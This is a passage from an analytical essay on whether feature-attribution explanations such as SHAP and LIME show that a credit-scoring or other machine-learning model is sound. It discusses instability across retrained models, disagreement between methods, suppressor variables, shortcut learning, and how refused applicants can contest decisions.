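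The formulas give different scores when the records disagree. An applicant with an average income who exaggerates on the form has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. This applicant scores 0 under −2·x1, −1 under −x1 − x2, and +1 under −3·x1 + x2. Only −x1 − x2 rewards the exaggeration. The shares therefore contain information about the model, but it concerns applicants who don't appear in the data, so a client can't check it by looking at past loans.

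Conditional SHAP averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. It gives each record −1 under all three formulas because each record can be inferred from the other. These results are consistent, but they don't show which formula rewards exaggeration.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Two inputs rarely match exactly, but a close correlation can be enough to cause trouble. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a client might expect of a ranking:

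- **Faithful:** it puts one input above another whenever the model's importance score for that input is higher.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can have all three if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. They call this condition the Rashomon property, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

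The proof takes four lines. Suppose one trained model relies more on the payroll record. Another, trained on the same loans with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training), relies more on the form. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. Either choice is unfaithful to one of the models. The proof was also verified in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

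The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the condition. No single order can describe two models that order the inputs differently. The important question for a client is how often training produces such models. In its subtitle, the paper attributes the problem to collinearity, meaning strong correlation between inputs, but its experiments suggest that the inputs must also be about equally important.

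### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models' rankings. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, the share was 93%. These figures overstate the problem for a client who sees only the top five inputs, because a single unstable pair near the bottom of the ranking was enough for a dataset to count.

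The most extreme case came from a breast cancer dataset, where two measurements of cell size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the instability in this dataset came from evaluating each model on different patients. Using the same patients throughout reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

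Sampling error in SHAP explains little of this. With 20 neural networks trained on the same data, 87% of pairs were unstable. When the researchers recalculated one network's SHAP values 20 times with different reference patients, only 11% of pairs were unstable, and using more reference patients lowered this to 4%.

For credit, the researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight inputs, five of which were related kinds of income such as salary, bonus and overtime. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models they used. Five overlapping income inputs make such changes likely, and a lender that described both salary and bonus as "insufficient income" would hide many of them. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, the researchers found no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history had a correlation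 of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so their order never changed.

A builder can get around the theorem by giving up one of the three properties. One option is to give up completeness and report ties or groups, for example that income and debt ratio are jointly the main factors. Another is to give up stability, describing one fixed model and accepting that the next one may differ. The builder can also remove redundant inputs, but this changes the model and may lose useful information.

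Caraker and colleagues prefer to average the importance scores of many retrained models and report ties where the averages are too close to separate. On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of order changes within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the perimeter and area of the cells, the rate was 30% after 25 models and reached zero only after 50.

Averaging importance across models can misdescribe each of them, which matters a great deal in lending. If half the trained models use −2·x1 and the other half use −2·x2, the average gives x1 and x2 equal importance, which isn't true of any of the models. A lender has to explain a refusal in terms of the model that made it, so it would do better to report that model's own ranking and add a warning about the pairs that could change places. Caraker and colleagues also suggest this when people need to understand one particular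 model.

### Equally good models with different drivers

Models can be equally accurate but rely on different parameters even without near-identical inputs. In an earlier example, a lending model predicted just as well after its builder replaced debt with postcode. Both lists of parameters would be correct, but the client would approve one and probably reject the other.

When a builder tells a client "this is what matters", the client may therefore hear two different claims: that these inputs matter to the model the builder delivered, and that they matter for predicting default, so any good model would use them. A faithful explanation can support the first claim. To support the second, the builder would have to train many models of similar accuracy and report which inputs all of them rely on. If missed payments rank near the top in every model, the client has learned something about default.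 If debt ranks near the top in only half of them, its place on the list depended partly on which model the builder happened to deliver.

It often helps the client that many good models exist. If the delivered model relies on postcodes, the builder may be able to replace it with one that doesn't, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a builder can also search through equally accurate models for the one whose list the client will like best. Such a list can be completely faithful to its model, but the client should give less weight to how sensible it looks.

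Models that match on past loans may also differ on future ones. The three income formulas were indistinguishable until an applicant exaggerated. If the builder can't explain why training produced one formula rather than another, a client who expects applicants to exaggerate should test how the model responds when they do.

### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can produce different lists for the same model and decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods to explain models to customers and managers. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top inputs, a different order or a different sign. Almost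 none expected the numbers themselves to match, because they knew LIME and SHAP measure different things.

One interviewee, a data scientist, had seen two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal. The interviewee concluded that the prediction "can be trusted with the former explanation, but not with the latter". This is a strange way to evaluate a model, since the model and its prediction were the same in both cases. The data scientist was judging the model by whichever explanation matched a prior belief about bankruptcy.

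Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement among six methods on several kinds of model. One was a neural network that predicted from seven inputs whether COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm, would rate a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and at least as bad for neural networks as for simple regressions. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered.

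The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to about 25 people, roughly half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When participants chose between methods, they often favoured SHAP. In 86% of answers about how they resolved such conflicts in their own work, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know. A client who receives one chart would not learn that a second method had contradicted it.

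*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a follow-up from 2023, proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that either is right once a builder has trained the model to produce it.

Explanations can also change with how an input is represented. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then gave the same model ages rounded to the middle of an age band. The predicted category changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of them, depending on the bands, the category stayed the same but the share that SHAP attributed to age changed substantially. The ranking of inputs barely changed, and the same three typically stayed on top.

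This is fairly reassuring for clients, who mostly look at the top of the list, but it is a problem for anyone who reads meaning into the length of a bar. With three equally wide bands, the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Patel shows that SHAP correctly explained the model's response to these rounded ages, so this isn't quite an error by SHAP. LIME's results varied so much between repeated runs on identical data that in four of the six conditions Patel could not distinguish the effect of rounding from noise.

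Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement comes from the methods answering different questions, not from the model. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then comparing their reference cases and how they treat absent inputs, and then measuring the sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real one. Their argument helps explain the conflicts, but the data scientist with two charts about a bankruptcy still has to decide which question the client wanted answered.

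### What a correct share can leave out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. This limit applies even when there is only one model and one method. It covers methods that, like SHAP, have two of Shapley's four properties: the shares add up to the difference from the reference case, and when two models are added together, their shares add too.

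For example, in the lending model, an applicant with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 50 scores 18. Debt's share of that score is 8 points, measured against someone whose ratio is 30. A second model could add 1.6 to the score for each point of debt ratio between 30 and 40, and subtract 0.8 for each point above 40. This applicant would get the same score, and debt the same share. But if the applicant cuts the ratio to 40, the score falls to 14 in the lending model and rises to 26 in the second, high enough for the lender to refuse the loan. The share of 8 is correct for both models, but the applicant can't tell from it whether paying off debt would help.

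The theorem does not rule out testing the models directly. Running each model again with a debt ratio of 40 answers the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. The theorem also shows only what can happen, not how often it does. In a linear model, you can tell the direction of an input's effect from its share if you know the reference case. The SHAP tools in the FinRegLab study also did much better than random choice on complex credit models.

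### When the builder and the auditor have opposed interests

The discussion so far has assumed that the builder is trying to describe the model honestly, but a builder with an interest in the outcome can make explanations look harmless. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative situations and those where the giver and receiver of an explanation want different things. An engineer debugging a model wants to choose the explanation that reveals its faults, but a lender defending a refusal has no such incentive.

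Their argument applies even when no one lies. In the earlier calculation for the refused applicant, missed payments ranked first with one reference case and debt with another, and both answers were correct. When several explanations are defensible, whoever picks one has an advantage. An auditor can't refute that choice by pointing to the true explanation, because there is no agreed way to identify one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unsuited to the transparency the law expects in these situations.

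An auditor in this position needs access to the model, not just the builder's charts. With access, the auditor can choose the reference cases and applicants, and often test the suspected behaviour directly. The auditor should also insist on examining the exact model in use, because a builder could fail the audit, retrain in good faith and pass. Caraker and colleagues show that if a stand-in for race and an innocent input are closely correlated and about equally important, an audit based on one model's SHAP ranking will flag the stand-in about half the time, depending on the random seed.

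Clients are somewhere between these two situations. The builder wants to make a sale and keep the contract, while the client wants a model that works, and these aims only partly overlap. The client's position also changes when it passes the builder's list on to a refused applicant, because the client then has to defend a decision.

### What disclosure repairs

The usual reply to these criticisms is that many of the failures come from undocumented choices. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table applies it to the SHAP explanation for the applicant who scored 34.

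| What to disclose | In the lending example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | The lending formula; the score, not the refusal |
| What counts as an input, and how the results are displayed | M and D, ungrouped, with signs |
| Reference case | No missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 |
| What replaces an absent input | The reference value |
| Orders or samples used | Both possible orders |
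| Mathematical properties | The shares add up to 24, among others |
| Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Changing the weight of 5 to 1 lowers the share of missed payments from 13 to 5 |
| Fidelity and stability | Infidelity of 6 on three changes; the shares jump when D passes 40 |
| Known weaknesses | Two shares can't show the extra 6-point rule |

With this information, another analyst could reproduce the 13 and 11, see why a different reference case gives 8 and 11, and avoid mistaking the difference for a fault in the model. The last row may help the client most. In Sarpong and Commey's example, a credit-risk model with 14 inputs, the builder discloses in that row that income and debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that the method understates their joint effect. A lender that reads this knows not to rely on how the list ranks those two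 inputs.

None of the checklist's ten items, however, requires the builder to retrain the model and see whether the ranking survives. The stability item concerns small changes to the applicant's data. A builder could therefore complete the checklist even if retraining with a different random seed would swap the model's top two inputs. In the wording Caraker and colleagues offer for this case, the builder names the correlated group, gives the estimated rate at which the order changes, and tells readers to treat the inputs as interchangeable. Adding this wording would require training at least a handful of extra models, which is feasible for most credit models.

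Disclosure also can't make one explanation the right one. The builder still chooses the reference case, and a client with no training in the subject is unlikely to object to "no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30" or know what else to ask for. Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for authors and reviewers of research papers, who can question each other's choices. In a client meeting, someone independent would have to question the builder's choices.

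With full disclosure, a fidelity test on realistic cases and a few retrained models, a builder can support a modest version of the premise, that this model relies heavily on missed payments and debt and would probably still do so if retrained. The exact order of the inputs and the points attached to each hold only for the stated reference case and method. Most clients would lose little by hearing the modest version, since this is about all they remember from the chart.

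## Whether sensible parameters show a sound model

Even if the list is accurate and the lending model relies on missed payments and debt, as the builder says, a loan officer who approves the list confirms only that these factors are related to default. Lenders already knew that, and it doesn't show that the model turns an applicant's missed payments and debt into the right score.

### What the shares leave out

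If the builder mistakenly starts the lending model's formula from 0 instead of 10, every score falls by 10 points. The applicant with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 50 now scores 24 instead of 34 and gets the loan. The reference applicant's score also falls, from 10 to 0, so the gap between them is still 24 points, and the Shapley values are still 13 for missed payments and 11 for debt.

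This is true of Shapley values in general. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes, adding a constant does not change them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for a linear model when SHAP treats absent inputs as independent:

share of input i = weight of input i × (applicant's value − average value)

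The formula omits the constant that a linear model adds to every score, so no chart of these shares can show whether that constant is right.

Permutation scores do not help either, although they use real outcomes. In the earlier example without the extra rule, the model had an average squared error of 1,223, against 1,275 for a guess of 15% for everyone. If every score is 10 points too low, the model's error rises to 1,323, which is worse than the guess. Shuffling missed payments still adds 32 to the error and shuffling debt still adds 72. The builder could therefore show the client a correct and sensible ranking for a model that predicts worse than a single number would. (Comparing scores with outcomes would reveal the missing 10 points.)

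A chart of average absolute SHAP values, a common way to summarise a whole model, also hides the direction of every effect. Suppose the builder accidentally swaps the labels for repaid and defaulted loans, so that the "risk" score is really the chance of repayment. The refused applicant now scores 66 and the reference applicant 90, and the shares become −13 and −11. A lender that accepts the lower-scoring half of its applicants would be lending to the riskier half, but the chart would look the same as before because it drops the minus signs.

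This mistake is easier to catch than the missing constant. Most of the practitioners Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed check signs, and any explanation of a single decision that includes signs would show missed payments lowering the risk. Permutation scores of −32 and −72 would also reveal the swap. They are negative because scrambling the inputs of a reversed model brings its predictions closer to the truth.

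### Odd parameters in a good model

A client might accept that a sensible list proves little and still expect a strange one to prove that something is wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a small counterexample. A model has to predict Y from two inputs, X1 and X2. X2 has nothing to do with Y, but it contaminates the measurement of X1:

X1 = Y − X2

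Since X1 + X2 = Y, the best model adds the two inputs and is always right. If Y is 1 and X2 is 3, then X1 is −2, and the model correctly returns −2 + 3 = 1. Measured against a reference case where both inputs are zero, X1 gets a share of −2 and X2 gets 3. X2, which carries no information about Y, gets the larger share, while X1, which is informative, seems to count against the right answer.

Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but whose patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, diabetes raises the reading by 40 and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, with some random noise. With their figures, a reading of 130 means a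 99% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 20 units, 21% after 60 units, and less than 0.1% after 100. For the same reading, a good model therefore has to lower its estimate when the breakfast was bigger. Someone who read this as a fact about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Something similar could happen in lending. Suppose holiday spending raises everyone's debt ratio by 10 points each December, but neither this increase nor the month of application has any bearing on who defaults. Leaving aside the extra rule, a good model would subtract 4 points from every December score. The chart would then list "applied in December" as a point in the applicant's favour, and any loan officer would find that absurd. But if the builder deleted the adjustment to please the officer, every December score would be 4 points too high.

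Haufe and colleagues use suppressors to test explanation methods. They say a method has the *statistical association property* if it gives an input significant importance only when that input is statistically associated with the target. X2 is not associated with the target, so a method with this property must give it no significant importance.

Most popular methods fail. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what they return for a model with one informative input and one suppressor. SHAP gives the suppressor a share whether it treats absent inputs as independent or conditions on the present ones. LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence curves and counterfactuals also fail. So do fidelity tests that remove inputs, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. Looking only at the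 top of the list is not a reliable remedy, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. (Permutation importance did at least always rank the informative input higher in this example.)

The methods that pass account for how the inputs vary together in real data. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example with X1 and X2, the output equals Y, which is unrelated to X2, so X2 gets zero. "Applied in December" would also get zero, because December applicants would score the same on average as other applicants.

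The LIME paper describes a doctor who learns that a model diagnosed flu because of sneezing and a headache, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Haufe and colleagues object that experts often don't expect suppressors, so comparing these explanations with expert knowledge is not a straightforward way to validate or reject a model. They say the same about protected attributes such as race and sex. A hiring model with a weight on sex may be treating men and women differently, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another input.

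The drawback of the statistical association property is that a method with it has to give each coin in the earlier example zero importance, although the two coins together determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe accept that measuring one input at a time is therefore not enough. Their own version of Shapley values gives breakfast no importance and can still detect combinations, but the builder has to know which variables cause which.

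Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method that corrects a LIME-style explanation by checking how the inputs vary among similar cases. It needs only the training data. They tested it on an artificial problem where two inputs mattered only in combination and a third contained only noise. LIME and a version of SHAP gave the noise input substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none.

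Most of this evidence comes from examples that researchers built to contain a suppressor, and it doesn't show how common suppressors are in credit models. A client who sees an odd parameter can still ask the builder whether it predicts the outcome on its own, and whether the model predicts worse without it. An input that is useless alone but improves the model may be a suppressor or part of a combination, so looking strange is not a good enough reason to remove it.

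### The model or the world

Some researchers would say this criticism applies the wrong standard. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) treats explanation in this field as understanding how a model works, not how the world works. By that standard, a share of 3 for X2 is correct because the model does add X2.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right standard for an explanation depends on its purpose. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with rankings from SHAP values that treat absent inputs as independent than with rankings from conditional SHAP values. A refused applicant wants to know what would change the prediction of this lender's model, so explanations that are "true to the model" are more useful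 for that purpose.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite for scientific discovery. In their simulation of a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional version recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than one particular model, and accepts importance being spread across related genes. Chen and colleagues still consider truth to the model the best choice for most uses.

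A share can be misleading even as a description of the model. Haufe and colleagues point out that if X2 rose by 1 in the real world, X1 would fall by 1 and the model's output would stay the same. The share of 3 describes what happens when software changes X2 and holds X1 fixed, but in the real world X2 never changes without X1.

The larger problem for a client is that if an explanation describes only the model, as this defence holds, then a sensible explanation cannot show that the model is right about borrowers. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that the reason to believe a model's predictions is its record when tested against the world, however faithful the explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also concludes that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world". Critics and defenders of these methods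 disagree about whether the methods are faulty, but neither side gives the client grounds to infer from a sensible explanation that the model is sound.

The two kinds of explanation can coincide. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* proves that Shapley values also measure what each characteristic reveals about default in the population if three conditions hold. The model's probabilities must be exactly right, the calculation must fill in absent inputs conditionally on the present ones, and it must average probabilities instead of log odds. A client who already knew that the first condition held would not need the chart to check the model.

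### Sensible parameters in a bad model

A list of significant parameters can look harmless because the builder removed an input, even though the model reconstructs that input from others. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict who would die within five years. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. As with the postcode that the lending model ignored, SHAP with independent inputs gave body mass index a value of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero value. A lender that had excluded race could likewise get a list without race from a model that still depended on it through other inputs. Conditional SHAP can help detect this, although Chen and colleagues note other ways to find stand-ins, such as looking at correlations.

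Some stand-ins are themselves sensible parameters. Recent immigrants often have short credit histories in their new country, however reliably they repaid loans in the old one. Suppose that short histories go with more defaults among people born in the country but not among immigrants. A model that adds the same number of risk points for everyone with a short history would overstate the immigrants' risk. "Short credit history" would look equally reasonable on the list whether or not the pattern held for both groups. To find the problem, the lender would have to compare the default rates of people with short and long histories within each group.

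A sensible parameter can also contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that won't hold in use. For example, the builder might count missed payments up to the day of the data export instead of the day each borrower applied. For borrowers who defaulted, M would then include missed payments on the loan whose outcome the model is supposed to predict. Missed payments would become an extremely strong predictor, and seeing them at the top of the list would reassure the loan officer. Past loans held back for testing would contain the same error, so the test results would be excellent too. But new applicants can't have missed payments on a loan they don't have yet, so the model would treat many of them as far too safe.

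Medical models have used shortcuts like this. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) mentions some that relied on chest tubes and X-ray markers instead of signs of disease. A chest tube is a treatment, so it appears in images of patients doctors have already diagnosed. If an explanation highlighted the chest, a radiologist might well approve of it, even though the model had detected the tube and not the disease.

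### An experiment with watermarks

A well-known 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that explanations can expose a model's shortcuts. They applied a method that highlights important pixels to a model that sorted pictures of horses and cars, and the method highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one of the two classes, so the method seemed to have revealed what the model had learned.

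In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published an experiment that added the missing comparison with models that had not learned the shortcut. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. One had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. They trained 25 neural networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table shows the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more likely to be a dog than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

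| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and they did much worse once it no longer helped to tell dogs from cats. Networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal did not have this problem.

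The researchers applied five explanation methods, including a version of SHAP. If these methods reveal what a model has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in the networks with the shortcut. But in all three kinds of network, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about average importance when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on uneven or even watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in networks that had trained without watermarks.

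Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to *salience*, meaning how much something stands out in the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the numerical coding of colours, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the networks performed about as well as before. However, some methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

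A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and varied the lightness of each whole picture. The scores of networks that had learned to use lightness as a shortcut fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being informative. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

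The experiments covered one type of network and the methods' default settings, and a loan application has no edges or bright pixels, so the percentages don't apply to credit. The small difference between networks with and without the shortcut was consistent, so the explanations contained some information about it. The watermark in the 2019 pictures may well have been a shortcut, but the method would probably have highlighted it even if the network hadn't used it. Credit models need the same comparison, so a builder who says that an explanation would reveal a shortcut should be able to show that the explanation looks different when there is none.

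### The pneumonia model

In at least one famous case, reading a model's drivers revealed a serious fault. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had been going straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of it would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

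The project also had a more accurate neural network, trained on the same data, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team decided not to use it on patients, largely because it might contain other such patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model with a readable curve for each input. They found the asthma effect again and showed that an expert could edit it out.

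Asthma is a sensible parameter for a model of pneumonia deaths, so the doctors would probably have approved the model if they had seen only a ranking of inputs by average absolute importance. They noticed the fault because the rule gave the direction of asthma's effect, and they could interpret that direction only because they knew how hospitals treated these patients. The direction in the breakfast example is equally surprising, but that model is right. The two explanations look much the same, so the client needs to know how the data came about.

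The pneumonia case also suggests that explanations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for proving it sound. One strange rule was enough to stop the team, but many sensible rules would not have shown that the neural network was safe.

### What a strange explanation proves about one decision

Refused applicants can make the same kind of check when they receive an explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask how much someone can prove by finding that an explanation conflicts with common sense. They distinguish four things that may be wrong, and the table applies these to the applicant who scored 34.

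| Their term | What is wrong | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision doesn't fit what the lender wanted to know | The applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision isn't the one that the true probability would justify | No more than 25% of applicants with the same true facts default |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision about some similar applicant is epistemically wrong | The lender wrongly accepts or refuses someone with a debt ratio of 48 |
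| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimate for some similar applicant is wrong | Someone similar scores 36 when the true risk is 30%, and either figure means refusal |

A decision can be normatively wrong without being epistemically wrong, for example when the lender correctly follows its policy and refuses someone who would have repaid.

Common sense about lending often takes the form of simple rules, such as that very similar people should get the same decision, or that a stronger applicant should not get a worse estimate than a weaker one. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when such a rule is correct and an explanation proves that the model breaks it, the applicant has established only that there is an error somewhere near their own case.

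Their counterexample uses a single measure of financial strength, x. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to accept everyone above 0.5. The model badly misestimates this chance, as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the lender accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

A lender refuses an applicant with a strength of 0.2, who learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. The applicant rightly complains that two such similar people should get the same decision. But the lender should have refused both, so its mistake was accepting the person with 0.26.

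LIME may show an applicant with a strength of 0.6 that greater strength lowers their estimated chance of repaying, which is also a real fault in the model. The model puts this applicant's chance at 0.8 instead of 0.6. The lender still correctly accepts the applicant and everyone whose strength is within 0.1 of theirs.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. They also cover Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes, and compare those conditions with rules about what should be a sufficient reason for a decision. A conflict with a common-sense rule proves nothing about the model if the rule itself is wrong. For example, a lender can have good grounds for treating a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from volatile self-employment.

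They found a real conflict in a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A large decision tree refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not turn a refusal into an acceptance, so at least one of the two decisions looks wrong, but the explanation does not show which. The tree was right about 68% of the test borrowers. Since 70% of the borrowers in the dataset were good risks, calling everyone creditworthy would have done better. The strange explanation was a symptom of a poor model, but a client would learn how poor from its test accuracy.

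### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a lender's decision under the lender's own standards, and a list of significant parameters is not one of them.

The clearest evidence against a decision is proof that the lender used wrong data. If the two missed payments recorded for the applicant who scored 34 belong to someone else with the same name, the correct score is 18 and the lender should grant the loan. This argument assumes that the model is right, but the lender could reject that assumption only by doubting the model it relies on. To use such evidence, applicants need to be able to see their recorded data and try corrected values in the model.

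Disagreement among equally well-supported models can also count against a decision. Suppose the builder repeats the training process 100 times, varying only choices that nobody has a good reason to prefer, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 accept. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random from this process has at least an estimated 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. That seems a better reason for a careful review than for automatic reversal, since most of the models still refuse. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be wrong, for example if they had all trained on data with the wrongly dated missed payments.

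The third kind is information the model never received. The applicant might show that both payments were late because of a stay in hospital, and that a new job has since doubled their income. These facts may make the refusal wrong even if it was right given the original inputs. Lenders rarely have a model that can take such facts into account, so the applicant and lender usually have to negotiate.

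Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are correct. Their proof works for a lender that refuses applicants above a 50% risk of default, but not for every threshold. For example, a lender with a 25% threshold would accept 100 applicants with a 20% risk each, and 20 would default. If new evidence shows that 50 of them have a 10% risk and the other 50 a 30% risk, the lender refuses the riskier group, 35 of whom would have repaid, and 5 of those it accepts default. Wrong decisions rise from 20 to 40. But a 25% threshold implies that a default costs the lender three times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. If each such refusal costs one unit, the lender's losses fall from 60 to 50. More evidence therefore improves decisions by the lender's own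 measure of cost, even where it means refusing more people who would have repaid.

Lenders may object that it would be expensive to train extra models, open their systems to queries and read each applicant's evidence, and that doing so could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions may become meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

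## Whether clients can tell a good model from a bad one

A loan officer who hears that missed payments and debt drive the lending model will probably feel that they understand it. Predicting its scores is harder, because the builder's explanation leaves out the extra 6 points for applicants who have both problems. Detecting that the model is wrong takes more than predicting its scores, since someone who had memorised the formula could predict every score without knowing whether a third of the applicants who score 34 default.

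The last premise behind "the algorithm works" is that the client can judge both the list of significant parameters and the model. Judging the model means detecting its faults, but many experiments measure only whether people feel they understand the model or whether they can predict its outputs.

### Feeling, predicting and describing

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several of these things in the same people. They recruited 200 adults with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained one peak or valley that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap like those that attribution methods produce highlighted where to look. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more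 without feedback.

Each participant got explanations of one fixed quality. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part of the curve. Guessing would give 50% correct predictions.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
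| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than with fully correct explanations, and going down to 55% made no further meaningful difference. Even with fully correct explanations, some people predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than three quarters right.

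Among people shown fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of those 23 named the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they wrote down, since a shape in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Still, a client who can predict a model's decisions may be wrong about how it makes them.

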